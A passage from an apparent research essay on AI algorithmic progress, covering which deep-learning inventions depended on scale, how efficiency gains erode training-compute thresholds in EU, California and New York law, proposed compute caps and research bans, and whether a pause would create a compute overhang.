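Lourie and colleagues decided where to put normalization in a Transformer using only models of up to 134 million weights. Their more than 1,500 training runs together took about as much compute as five runs with a billion weights. They already knew the accepted answer, and they warn that the approach isn't suited to comparing different training data.

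Large runs can still make discovery easier. Forethought points out that at today's scale, even a badly built Transformer would obviously beat an LSTM. At small scale, a poorly chosen learning rate could hide much of a sixfold gain.

Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers is a stronger candidate for an invention that needed scale. Forethought thinks it may have produced the largest recent leap in AI performance. Training can reward correct answers only if the model sometimes finds them, so the method may do little for a weak model. Forethought considers the evidence suggestive but not conclusive.

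### Which inventions could have come a decade earlier?

The judgments in this table are rough, and the last column relies mostly on experiments that people ran later, knowing what to look for.

| Invention | Date | Could someone have thought of it ten years earlier? | Could a test have shown its value then? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better starting weights | 2010 | Yes | Probably, in five-layer networks |
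| ReLU in deep networks | 2011 | Yes, Fukushima had used the unit in 1969 | Perhaps, on small photographs |
| Dropout | 2012 | Yes | Yes, on handwritten digits |
| Batch normalization | 2015 | Yes | Probably, in deep sigmoid networks |
| Residual connections | 2015 | Yes, the LSTM used a similar idea | Only in networks of more than about 20 layers |
| Transformer | 2017 | Perhaps, but attention was not yet in use | Probably, on a small scale |
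| Chinchilla scaling | 2022 | Perhaps | No, the gain was too small at the time |

Dropout is the clearest case of an invention that didn't depend on more compute, since it helped even Karpathy's 1989-sized digit reader. Batch normalization is a less certain case, but it would probably have solved a known problem, the failure of five-layer sigmoid networks. Chinchilla scaling clearly did depend on compute. It corrected a mistake that makes almost no difference near 10¹⁹ FLOP, so the mistake wasn't worth correcting until developers trained much larger models.

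### Better methods as a reason to buy compute

A better method can also make extra compute worth buying. Before residual connections, for example, a 34-layer network did worse than an 18-layer one, so developers had no reason to pay for the extra layers.

A higher scaling exponent has a similar effect. With the exponents that Gundlach and colleagues measured, ten times the compute removes 14% of an LSTM's reducible loss but 19% of a modern Transformer's. A scale-invariant gain doesn't change this percentage, but it can still encourage spending if it makes a model good enough to sell or leads investors to expect that the next model will be.

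*Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) reports that leading companies' investment in compute tripled each year on average over 15 years. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* says that OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, and that Anthropic sought more compute because demand for its models was rising rapidly. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* describes this as a loop in which better AI brings in money for more compute, which produces better AI, but says that most of the money comes from outside investors rather than customers. These figures don't separate demand created by better methods from demand created by earlier increases in compute.

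### What remains of the distinction

A compute-equivalent gain doesn't depend on how anyone found the better method. At 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, switching from Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla scaling cuts the compute needed by a factor of 3.7, and it would do so even if somebody had guessed the new rule without running any experiments. The research behind the rule took about eight times as much compute as one run of that size, and switching would save that much over about eleven such runs.

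So the distinction between movement along a curve and a shift of the curve is still useful, but only for comparing methods that already exist. Historians can't use it alone to work out what would have happened had compute stopped growing in 2012. Researchers would probably have missed Chinchilla scaling and been slower to find residual connections without the extra compute, but companies would have had less reason to buy that compute without the inventions. Compute deserves more of the historical credit because of the first effect, and the inventions deserve more because of the second, but nobody has measured either effect well enough to correct the shares.

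## Limits on training compute when methods improve

The European Union, California and New York all use training compute to decide which AI models need extra oversight. Some researchers want governments to forbid training runs above a certain size. Better methods weaken both kinds of rule because they let developers reach the same capability with less compute. How quickly the rules weaken depends on whether the gains come from a steady stream of inventions or from a few whose benefits grow with scale.

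### Thresholds in force

Lawmakers would rather regulate capability directly, but nobody can test a model before it exists. Before training, developers know roughly how much compute they will use. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* quotes the European Commission as saying that training a large model takes "considerable planning which includes the upfront allocation of compute resources".

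Compute also does fairly well on three criteria for reviewing California's law. According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*, the department must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result.

| Law | Training compute | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
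| EU AI Act | Over 10²⁵ FLOP | Notify the Commission, assess and reduce risks, report incidents, protect the model from theft |
| California's SB 53 | Over 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model and report incidents; developers with revenue over $500 million must also publish and follow a safety framework |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Over 10²⁶ operations | Much the same as California's, with a registration requirement for the large developers |

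Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 51*, current to July 2026, the EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has "high impact capabilities" and therefore poses systemic risk. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the developer can argue that its model lacks those capabilities, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold if it is as capable as the most advanced ones. The EU amended the AI Act in May 2026, as the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) describes, but did not change the threshold.

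California counts the compute used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as for the original training run, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

New York narrowed its law before it took effect. A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* reports that the 2025 version also covered models distilled from frontier models. The definition in the rewritten law, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, doesn't mention distillation. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the amendments also replaced a test of developers' compute spending with the $500 million revenue test.

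None of these laws prohibits training runs above a set amount of compute. New York's comes closest, since a large developer may not develop or operate a frontier model there without filing a disclosure statement, but the law doesn't limit the model's size.

Better methods undermine a cap on training compute more than they undermine a reporting threshold. A cap meant to stop anyone from building a certain kind of system fails if even one legal training run produces that system. When a capable model is trained with too little compute to require a report, the government loses some information but can still act later.

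### How fast a fixed number goes out of date

Suppose the compute needed for a given capability halves every h months. If it takes C₀ today, then after t months it takes

C(t) = C₀ × 2^(−t/h)

Hernandez and Brown measured how quickly the training compute needed for a given level of performance in image recognition fell, and found that it halved every 16 months. At that rate, a result that once took 10²⁵ FLOP would take 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP three years later, after 2.25 halvings. Ho and colleagues estimate that the requirement for language models halves every eight months, which would reduce it to 4.4 × 10²³ FLOP over the same period, after 4.5 halvings.

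The compute needed to reach a given level of performance falls tenfold in 53 months at the slower rate of improvement and in 27 months at the faster one. After that, a developer could match the performance of a model that only just exceeds California's training compute threshold today while staying below the EU's threshold.

The Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* argues that California will have to keep updating its threshold because efficiency doubles every 16 months. The conclusion is reasonable, but if the 16-month figure comes from the AlexNet measurements, it describes training runs several hundred million times smaller than 10²⁶ FLOP.

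The European Commission treats 10²³ FLOP of training compute as a rough sign that a model is general-purpose at all. In the data that Mertens and colleagues collected, Google's Flan-UL2 is above that threshold, at about 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP. Nvidia's Minitron 4B reached a similar score with about 2.5 × 10²¹, a fortieth of the threshold. However, Nvidia distilled Minitron from a larger model, and the count leaves out that model's compute. New York's distillation clause could have covered this kind of case at the frontier.

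### Raise the threshold or lower it?

A fixed threshold also goes out of date because developers keep buying more compute, so more models pass it. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would probably pass the EU threshold in the coming months. MLex reports that France and Germany have pushed to raise the threshold to ease the burden on their own companies, and that Yoshua Bengio is among the experts who support a revision.

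Whether to raise or lower the limit depends on its purpose. If it is meant to identify the most advanced models, it has to rise with the compute of the largest runs. At Epoch AI's rate of fivefold a year, 10²⁵ would become 1.25 × 10²⁷ after three years. To cover every model with a certain dangerous capability, the limit would instead have to fall to 4.4 × 10²³ over the same three years, at the faster of the two halving rates, which is about 2,800 times lower.

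The EU defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, which favors raising the threshold. California's law is harder to interpret. It defines catastrophic risk in absolute terms, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon, and a model that can give such help doesn't become harmless when a better one comes out. But the yearly review is supposed to keep the law's definition of covered models limited to those at the frontier. The legislature acknowledged in its findings that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that the state may then need another law.

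### Who benefits from better methods?

Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown argued in 2023 that greater efficiency has two effects. The access effect is that more people can afford to reach a given capability. The performance effect is that developers who already have a lot of compute can use the same improvements to build more capable systems. So the largest developers will probably discover dangerous capabilities first, and governments will have some time to prepare before those capabilities spread.

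This fits well with the results from Mertens and colleagues, who found that compute drove most progress at the frontier, while better methods greatly reduced the compute needed to reach modest scores. They warn that easier access also helps malicious users, though not necessarily to get the most advanced technology.

If gains grow with compute, the performance effect becomes stronger and small developers benefit less from each invention. Suppose an invention raises the scaling exponent from 0.08 to 0.10 and gives a developer with 10¹⁹ FLOP a gain of 2. A developer with 10²⁵ FLOP would then get a gain of 63.

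Gundlach and colleagues think something like this happened over the past decade. They estimate that at 10¹⁶ FLOP, better methods may have improved efficiency only 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain that Moore's law would give over ten years.

Rates of progress that include the Transformer's growing lead over LSTMs overstate how quickly a threshold becomes outdated, because that lead doesn't reduce the compute needed to match an existing Transformer. But a new invention could make a threshold outdated all at once. With the invention in the example, matching an old-method model of 10²⁵ FLOP would take only about 3.6 × 10²³, a larger fall than three years of halving every eight months. Tests at 10¹⁹ FLOP would have shown a saving of about half. Regulators could therefore see little change for years and then find that their threshold was far too high.

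### A first filter, and the case against it

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended compute thresholds in 2024 as a first filter. They argued that compute is a crude measure of risk, but it correlates with capability, is easy to measure, and can be known to regulators before a model exists. They would use it to choose which models to examine more closely, then use other evidence, such as capability tests, to decide what precautions the developer must take.

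Sara Hooker, who made the "hardware lottery" argument, argued in the same year that thresholds of this kind are shortsighted and likely to fail. She thinks the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changing fast. Small recent models often beat much larger old ones, and developers can improve a model in ways that add little to its training compute, for example by letting it use tools or spend longer on each answer. If governments use thresholds anyway, she wants the thresholds to adjust automatically as the field changes and to combine compute with other measures of risk.

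Later developments have supported Hooker on several of these points. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, was equivalent to a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. These models use much of their compute when people run them, and none of the three thresholds counts that. A speaker quoted by the law firm Pinsent Masons said DeepSeek had shown that "frontier capabilities can also be reached with less compute", and wanted the EU to adjust its threshold and add direct measures of capability.

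These are strong objections to relying on compute alone, which Heim and Koessler don't propose. If a compute filter catches a harmless model, the developer has to do some paperwork and testing, and in the EU can ask for an exemption. Missing a dangerous model is worse. In the EU, the Commission can designate models below the threshold, but someone has to notice them first. California chose not to include a similar power. A legislative committee's *SB53 APCP analysis September 2025* (2025) lists the exclusion of models below the compute threshold among the changes made to address opposition to the bill.

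Hooker's objection is therefore stronger against California's law than against the EU's. It would be weaker against both if compute and capability stayed closely linked at the frontier, as Mertens and colleagues found, because the filter would then at least catch each dangerous capability when it first appeared. Their data leave out reasoning models, so we can't tell from their results whether the link is still as close.

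### Adjustable thresholds and rules for developers

Article 51 requires the Commission to change the EU threshold when necessary, and lists "algorithmic improvements" as one possible reason. The Commission can do this without a new law. But Bertuzzi reported in April 2026 that the Commission hadn't committed to an update, despite requests from experts and EU governments. The threshold was still unchanged in the July text.

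California made it harder to change which developers its law covers. An earlier version of the bill let the Attorney General do this by regulation, but the legislature replaced that power with yearly recommendations from the Department of Technology, the first due by 1 January 2027. Starting in 2028, a new state office in New York will include any recommended changes to that state's law in a yearly report.

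There is good reason to be cautious about changing the limit often, because companies planning a training run want to know which rules will apply when it finishes. Frequent changes would remove some of the predictability that made compute attractive as a measure. A fixed schedule of changes would be more predictable, but lawmakers would have to choose a rate. Published estimates of how fast methods improve vary so much that a schedule based on one of them could easily be wrong by a factor of ten after three years.

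Another option is to regulate the developer instead of the model. A company with a large research budget would then remain subject to the rules even if its next model needed a tenth of the compute. California and New York do have a $500 million revenue test for developers, but it applies only to those that have already passed the compute threshold, so it can exempt companies but can't bring more under the rules. Revenue is also a poor measure because a well-funded laboratory with nothing to sell has no revenue.

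Total spending on research compute would be a better test than a threshold for single training runs, which largely misses the experiments that took most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. A rule based on a developer's total spending would still miss a small group that copies a dangerous capability cheaply. Its supporters have to assume that large developers will reach such capabilities first, as Pilz, Heim and Brown expect.

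### Caps, and bans on research into methods

In 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to stop the development of superhuman AI, published a draft international agreement that would cap the compute used in training runs. Forethought reports that the cap is 10²⁴ FLOP, about 1/500 of the compute used to train xAI's Grok 4. The draft would also restrict research into better methods. Its drafters call such a ban "controversial and normally a bad idea" but consider it necessary, partly because the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year.

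The table shows how long it would be before a training run at the cap could match Grok 4, if progress continued at a constant rate.

| Assumed improvement in efficiency | Time until 10²⁴ FLOP matches Grok 4 |
|---|---|
| Tenfold a year (Anson Ho's guess, including post-training) | 2.7 years |
| Threefold a year (the draft agreement) | 5.7 years |
| Doubling every 13 months (Forethought, with compute held at 10¹⁸ FLOP) | 9.7 years |
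| 1.57-fold a year (Patel and Han's small models) | 13.8 years |

The drafters could instead lower the cap each year to cancel out the gains. If they divided it by three each year, it would be about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP after five years, and the authorities would have to police a rapidly growing number of smaller computers.

Forethought argues that a research ban is less necessary if most gains from better methods grow with compute. In that case, past progress depended heavily on larger training runs, and a cap on training compute would prevent much future progress without any further rule. Gundlach and colleagues agree that limits on compute, including regulatory ones, may substantially slow progress in methods. Developers couldn't get the gains that appear only in large runs, and researchers might not notice some inventions.

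A cap of 10²⁴ FLOP on training compute leaves a lot of room for discovery. The research behind Chinchilla scaling took about 10²³ FLOP in total, and the Transformer experiments took far less. Researchers could have found most of the inventions discussed here under such a cap, including both of the large, scale-dependent ones.

The other problem is that Forethought's 13-month figure is for compute held at 10¹⁸ FLOP, a millionth of the cap, and Forethought notes that the rate would differ at another level. With the exponents from Gundlach's group, the Transformer's gain over the LSTM is roughly a hundred times larger at 10²⁴ FLOP than at 10¹⁸. Holding compute at the cap would therefore have slowed measured progress between 2017 and 2025 much less, if at all. Most of that gain would have arrived in one step, when someone invented the Transformer.

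A cap imposed now would start from methods that already include the Transformer. How long it stays effective depends on how quickly people improve on those methods at around 10²⁴ FLOP, which none of these studies measures. The small recent gains in controlled experiments suggest that the cap would last a long time. If another invention as important as the Transformer is likely, the cap would probably fail suddenly, and that risk is a better reason to restrict research than the threefold yearly trend.

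Restrictions on research into better methods would be hard to enforce. About half of the 36 innovations that Barnett studied needed no more hardware than eight H100 chips, so inspectors would have to watch small laboratories and perhaps individual researchers. Dangerous research is also hard to separate from the rest. A better optimizer helps to train a medical model as much as a dangerous one, so a ban on developing it would hold back both. But the same finding is also an argument for restricting research, because a cap on large training runs can't prevent discoveries that take only eight chips.

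Restricting methods while compute keeps growing looks even harder. Forethought describes a proposal called *AI 2040*, under which the largest runs would grow from 10²⁶ FLOP to 10³² by 2035 while governments slowed progress in methods. If the gains from better methods grow with scale, slowing that progress would get harder every year, because researchers need less skill to notice a larger gain. The plan would have a better chance if gains are mostly the same at every scale, since larger runs wouldn't make new methods easier to notice.

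## Overhangs: unused compute and unapplied methods

A pause on large training runs might only delay progress and then release it all at once. During the pause, chips would get cheaper and researchers would find better methods, and developers could use both as soon as it ended. People in this debate call an unused stock of compute or methods an overhang. A hardware overhang is accumulated compute that developers could use immediately if they had a new method or if a restriction were lifted. Using it up means moving quickly along the scaling curve. An algorithmic overhang is a stock of better methods that nobody has yet applied at full scale. Applying them shifts the curve for the largest runs in one step.

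### Where the terms come from

An early source is Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Hard takeoff* (2008). Yudkowsky thought computers were so far ahead of AI theory that "getting AI right could produce a huge, discontinuous jolt". Shulman and Sandberg developed this into an argument about timing in *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (2010), which Sandberg summarized in a blog post, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010). If hardware is the bottleneck, the first human-level AI will need about the largest computer its developers can afford, leaving little capacity to run more copies. If software is the bottleneck, computers will already be much more powerful than necessary when someone writes the program, so its developers can immediately run many copies, or much faster ones. The jump is therefore more abrupt if the software arrives later.

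AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* (2018) keeps this meaning, in which the spare hardware is for running AI systems. The debate about pauses mostly concerns hardware for training them. In AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* (2023), Zach Stein-Perlman measures an overhang by how far leading developers could quickly scale up training if they wanted to and were allowed to. *Computing overhang*, a reference entry on LessWrong, uses the term for cases where new algorithms exploit existing computers far better. Its example is a production-planning problem that computers solved 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988, with a factor of about 1,000 from hardware and 43,000 from algorithms. *Taboo “compute overhang”* advises people to define the term whenever they use it, or avoid it.

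The difference between training and running a model matters because generating a token takes about a third of the arithmetic of training on one. A cluster that trains a model on 15 trillion tokens in three months could, in principle, generate 45 trillion in the next three. At ten tokens a second each, that is more than half a million copies running at once. In *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang*, the pseudonymous writer devrandom (2024) expects millions. Sandberg's contrast doesn't hold for systems like these, since developers can be short of hardware for training and still have plenty for running copies. A pause on training would do little to reduce the hardware available for copies.

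### A two-year pause, worked through

Suppose a pause freezes the size of the largest training run for two years. Without the pause, the compute available for a run would grow fourfold a year, close to the historical rate, and methods would become 2.8 times as efficient each year, which matches the eight-month halving time that Ho and colleagues estimated. If the pause slows neither trend, developers end it with 4² = 16 times the compute and methods 2.8² ≈ 8 times as efficient. Their next full-sized run could have about 16 × 8 = 128 times the effective compute of the last one.

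After a pause, developers make in one step the same gain they would otherwise have made gradually, at about 11-fold a year. With the exponent that Gundlach and colleagues fitted to modern Transformers, a 128-fold increase removes 36% of the reducible loss.

The result is very sensitive to what else the pause slows down.

| What happens during the pause | Compute | Methods | Jump in effective compute |
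|---|---|---|---|
| Both trends continue | 16 | 8 | 128 |
| Efficiency doubles only every 13 months | 16 | 3.6 | 58 |
| Methods stall without large experiments | 16 | 1 | 16 |
| Methods stall, and with fewer new chips compute only doubles each year | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Budgets stay flat, chips get cheaper at the usual rate, and methods improve 30% a year | 1.7 | 1.7 | 3 |

The 13-month figure is Forethought's estimate for progress at a small, fixed amount of compute, and the 30% is Byrnes's guess, in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, for the core learning algorithm since the Transformer. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) assumes that investment in compute also drives progress in methods, so a slowdown in that investment would slow methods too. That would favor the lower rows. But a pause on large runs differs from a shortage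 of compute, because researchers could use the idle chips for many smaller experiments.

The 128-fold figure could also be too low. If the methods discovered during the pause raise the scaling exponent from 0.08 to 0.10, an eightfold gain at the permitted size becomes a 16-fold gain in runs 16 times as large, and the jump is 256-fold. Experiments below the limit would not have shown the full gain. Forethought gives a more extreme illustration, in which a method that yields a threefold gain today yields a 100-fold gain if researchers find it later and apply it with far more compute.

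### The argument that pauses are dangerous

The AI researcher Nora Belrose made the case in 2023 in *AI pause will likely backfire*. The part about overhangs has five premises:

1. A realistic pause would restrict AI training but leave chip development alone, because chips have so many other uses.
2. Chips would therefore keep improving, and the compute available for training would grow.
3. Governments would lift the pause quickly or haphazardly.
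4. Developers would then use the accumulated compute at once, and capabilities would jump.
5. A jump is more dangerous than the same progress spread over years, because researchers learn to make AI safe by working with each generation of models before the next one arrives.

Belrose also objects that a pause would push research underground or into less careful countries, and that a global pause could lead to tyranny. These objections would apply even without an overhang.

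Better chips alone would not build up much of an overhang in two years. Belrose assumes that the performance of graphics chips per dollar doubles every 2.5 years, which makes AI 16 times faster after ten years but only 1.7 times faster after two. Most of the 16-fold increase in the first row of the table would have to come from developers spending more, which they may not do under a pause. In *Against “argument from overhang risk”* (2023), the LessWrong author RobertM argues that a pause would reduce demand for nearly everything that drives progress, including chips, research, infrastructure and people entering the field. Anton Leicht, who opposes a pause, also doubts that the finances behind the current build-out would survive one, as he wrote in a 2026 exchange over *Contra Leicht on AI pauses*. That is a reason to expect a small overhang, though Leicht thinks developers would then look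 for other routes to advanced AI.

However, developers also buy chips to serve customers, and a pause on training wouldn't stop that. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes slowing AI by moving compute from capabilities research to other uses. In its example, a company cuts the share for capabilities research from 64% to 19% and raises the share for customers from 19% to 51%. The chips stay in use and are presumably still profitable, so investors have a reason to keep paying for more. If the rule ended, the company could more than triple its research compute without buying more chips. Larsen and Dean estimate that a 15% cap would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, by about a year, and they want governments to use that year to set up something more durable.

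Whether a pause would end suddenly is a political question. Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts points out in *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* (2023) that temporary bans often become permanent or give way to milder rules. In 1974, the US National Academy of Sciences called a halt to experiments with recombinant DNA, which strict guidelines replaced after a conference the following year. Stein-Perlman, however, notes that a limit could end overnight if it expired, a court struck it down, or a rival country's progress frightened the government into repealing it. He suggests a limit that rises gradually.

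Even if a pause ended suddenly, developers might need a long time to catch up. Stein-Perlman thinks a training run of 10²⁸ FLOP would go better if the same team had done one of 10²⁷ a year earlier, though he doesn't know how much better. Progress also leads to more progress, because better models bring in revenue and talent and speed up research. Data centers also take time to build. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* assumes that each tenfold increase in a company's stock of compute adds a year to the time needed to obtain it. On that assumption, a developer that had stopped building and then wanted 16 times as much compute would face a further delay of about 1.2 years. This argument fails if companies keep building during the pause, which they are more likely to do if they know when it will end.

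The last premise concerns what the extra time is for. Suppose AI would reach a dangerous level after two more years of normal progress. If a two-year pause is followed by a six-month catch-up, AI reaches that level after two and a half years. Society gains six months, but researchers get only six months with models better than today's instead of two years. If progress resumes at its old rate after the pause, AI reaches the dangerous level after four years, and researchers still get two years with better models. RobertM treats the speed of the catch-up as the central issue. A pause reduces researchers' time with advanced models only if developers use up the overhang faster than they would have made the same progress without a pause, and he doubts they could do it within months.

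Some benefits of delay don't require better models. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to negotiate an international agreement. Dario Amodei, to whom he is replying, calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", but the reasons Lifland quotes don't include overhang. They are competition with authoritarian states, the benefits of AI and the belief that it can be made safe. Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) finds that, for many of the assumptions it considers, the best course for people alive today is to develop the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment. Pausing that late gives researchers the advanced models Belrose thinks they need, but any sudden rebound would come at the most dangerous moment.

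Belrose's argument is also in some tension with her own case for gradual progress. She expects AI to improve slowly by default because extra compute brings diminishing returns, but those diminishing returns would also make the jump after a pause smaller. With the exponent used above, 16 times the compute removes 23% of the reducible loss, and 1.7 times removes only 5%. A small fall in loss can still greatly affect what a model can do, so diminishing returns weaken her argument without refuting it.

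The argument is strongest against a short pause with a known end date, during which companies keep buying chips to serve customers. It is much weaker against a pause that drives investors away or that governments relax in stages.

### Have other technologies rebounded?

Heninger looked through several hundred graphs of technological progress for a case in which something external stopped a technology's progress while its main input kept improving, and the technology then caught up. He found no good example. The closest was the land speed record, which stalled in 1939 because of the Second World War. Engineers developed jet engines for aircraft in the meantime, but private buyers couldn't easily get one until after 1958. In 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record, and speeds rose rapidly for two years without quite returning to the old trend.

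Progress in optical cables stalled and then caught up completely, but the cause was technical. One generation of cables needed three design changes at once, so it came late and brought a larger improvement.

A reader of *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies* suggested warships as an example. After a naval treaty ended in 1936, shipyards produced ten new battleships and 141 aircraft carriers. Designers had also learned to get more performance out of ships within the treaty's weight limits, much as researchers might find better methods under a cap on compute. But a world war would have caused a shipbuilding boom anyway.

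Heninger concludes that after a pause, AI progress would more likely resume at its old rate or a slower one. Racing cars are a tiny part of the market for jet engines, whereas AI is a major part of the market for graphics chips, so a pause in AI would slow progress in chips, its main input, more than a pause in racing would slow progress in jet engines. But his search is weaker evidence than its many graphs make it appear, because very few of those technologies had faced a ban that a government later lifted. A commenter at AI Impacts also argued that most technologies are limited by research into the technology itself, while AI may be limited by compute, which would keep getting cheaper during a pause.

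### The graphics cards of 2010 to 2012

The neural-network successes of 2010 to 2012 drew on a hardware overhang. Gamers had already paid for the development of the graphics cards on which Cireşan and colleagues trained their digit-recognition networks and the Toronto team trained AlexNet. Performance also jumped, as AlexNet's margin in the ImageNet contest showed.

Researchers used up the advantage of switching to a graphics card almost at once, since most teams in the 2013 ImageNet contest had adopted convolutional networks. They took much longer to use the rest of the available compute. A company could have bought thousands of cards in 2012, but three years later ResNet-50 used only about five times AlexNet's training compute. Training compute grew far more by the time of AlphaGo Zero, but that took five years and a great deal of new spending, and by then Google was using chips of its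 own design.

This partly supports the view that catching up takes time. In 2012 few people knew that larger networks would keep improving, and nobody had the software or the budget to train one on thousands of GPUs. Developers coming out of a pause today would have the software and know what to build, so they could use up an overhang much faster.

### What developers could scale up now

Some spare compute exists even without a pause. Epoch AI estimates that leading companies could keep increasing training compute fivefold a year for another one or two years by giving training a larger share of their chips, even if their total stock grew more slowly. That is an overhang of 5- to 25-fold in Stein-Perlman's sense, although using it would leave fewer chips for experiments and customers. Leicht nevertheless considers a minimal compute overhang one of the good features of the present situation.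 *Contra Leicht on AI pauses* replies that the overhang hardly matters, because AI systems that take over AI research will speed up progress far more than any overhang could.

Evidence of unapplied methods is harder to find, because companies keep their best ones secret. Companies normally have a small stock of them. If efficiency improves 2.8-fold a year and a company starts a full-sized run every six months, the methods it accumulates between runs will improve efficiency by a factor of about 1.7. Some published ideas also have yet to be tested at large scale, such as the two changes to the Transformer that Chen and colleagues projected would improve efficiency 2.7-fold at 10²⁵ FLOP. A much larger private stock seems unlikely while companies are competing, since each has a strong incentive to use proven methods in its next model.

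A limit on the largest models would remove that outlet. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) discusses a graph from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, on which pretraining loss has improved much faster over the past year or so. Pachocki proposes that developers agree not to go below a certain perplexity until they can understand and monitor AI behavior well enough. Because this limit applies to the loss itself, it wouldn't loosen as pretraining gets more efficient, as a cap on compute would. But Pachocki acknowledges that it wouldn't account for advances outside pretraining, and Larsen and colleagues add that developers could game the measure. Unused compute and unapplied pretraining methods would also build up while the limit was in place, and developers could use them together once they reached the agreed milestone.

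Methods can also be in full use at one company and unknown at another. Mertens and colleagues found that developers differed in efficiency by a factor of up to 61, so a leak could cause a jump in capability at a company that had the chips but not the methods. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) cite this as a reason to slow American companies, which would then have worse algorithms for Chinese competitors to steal.
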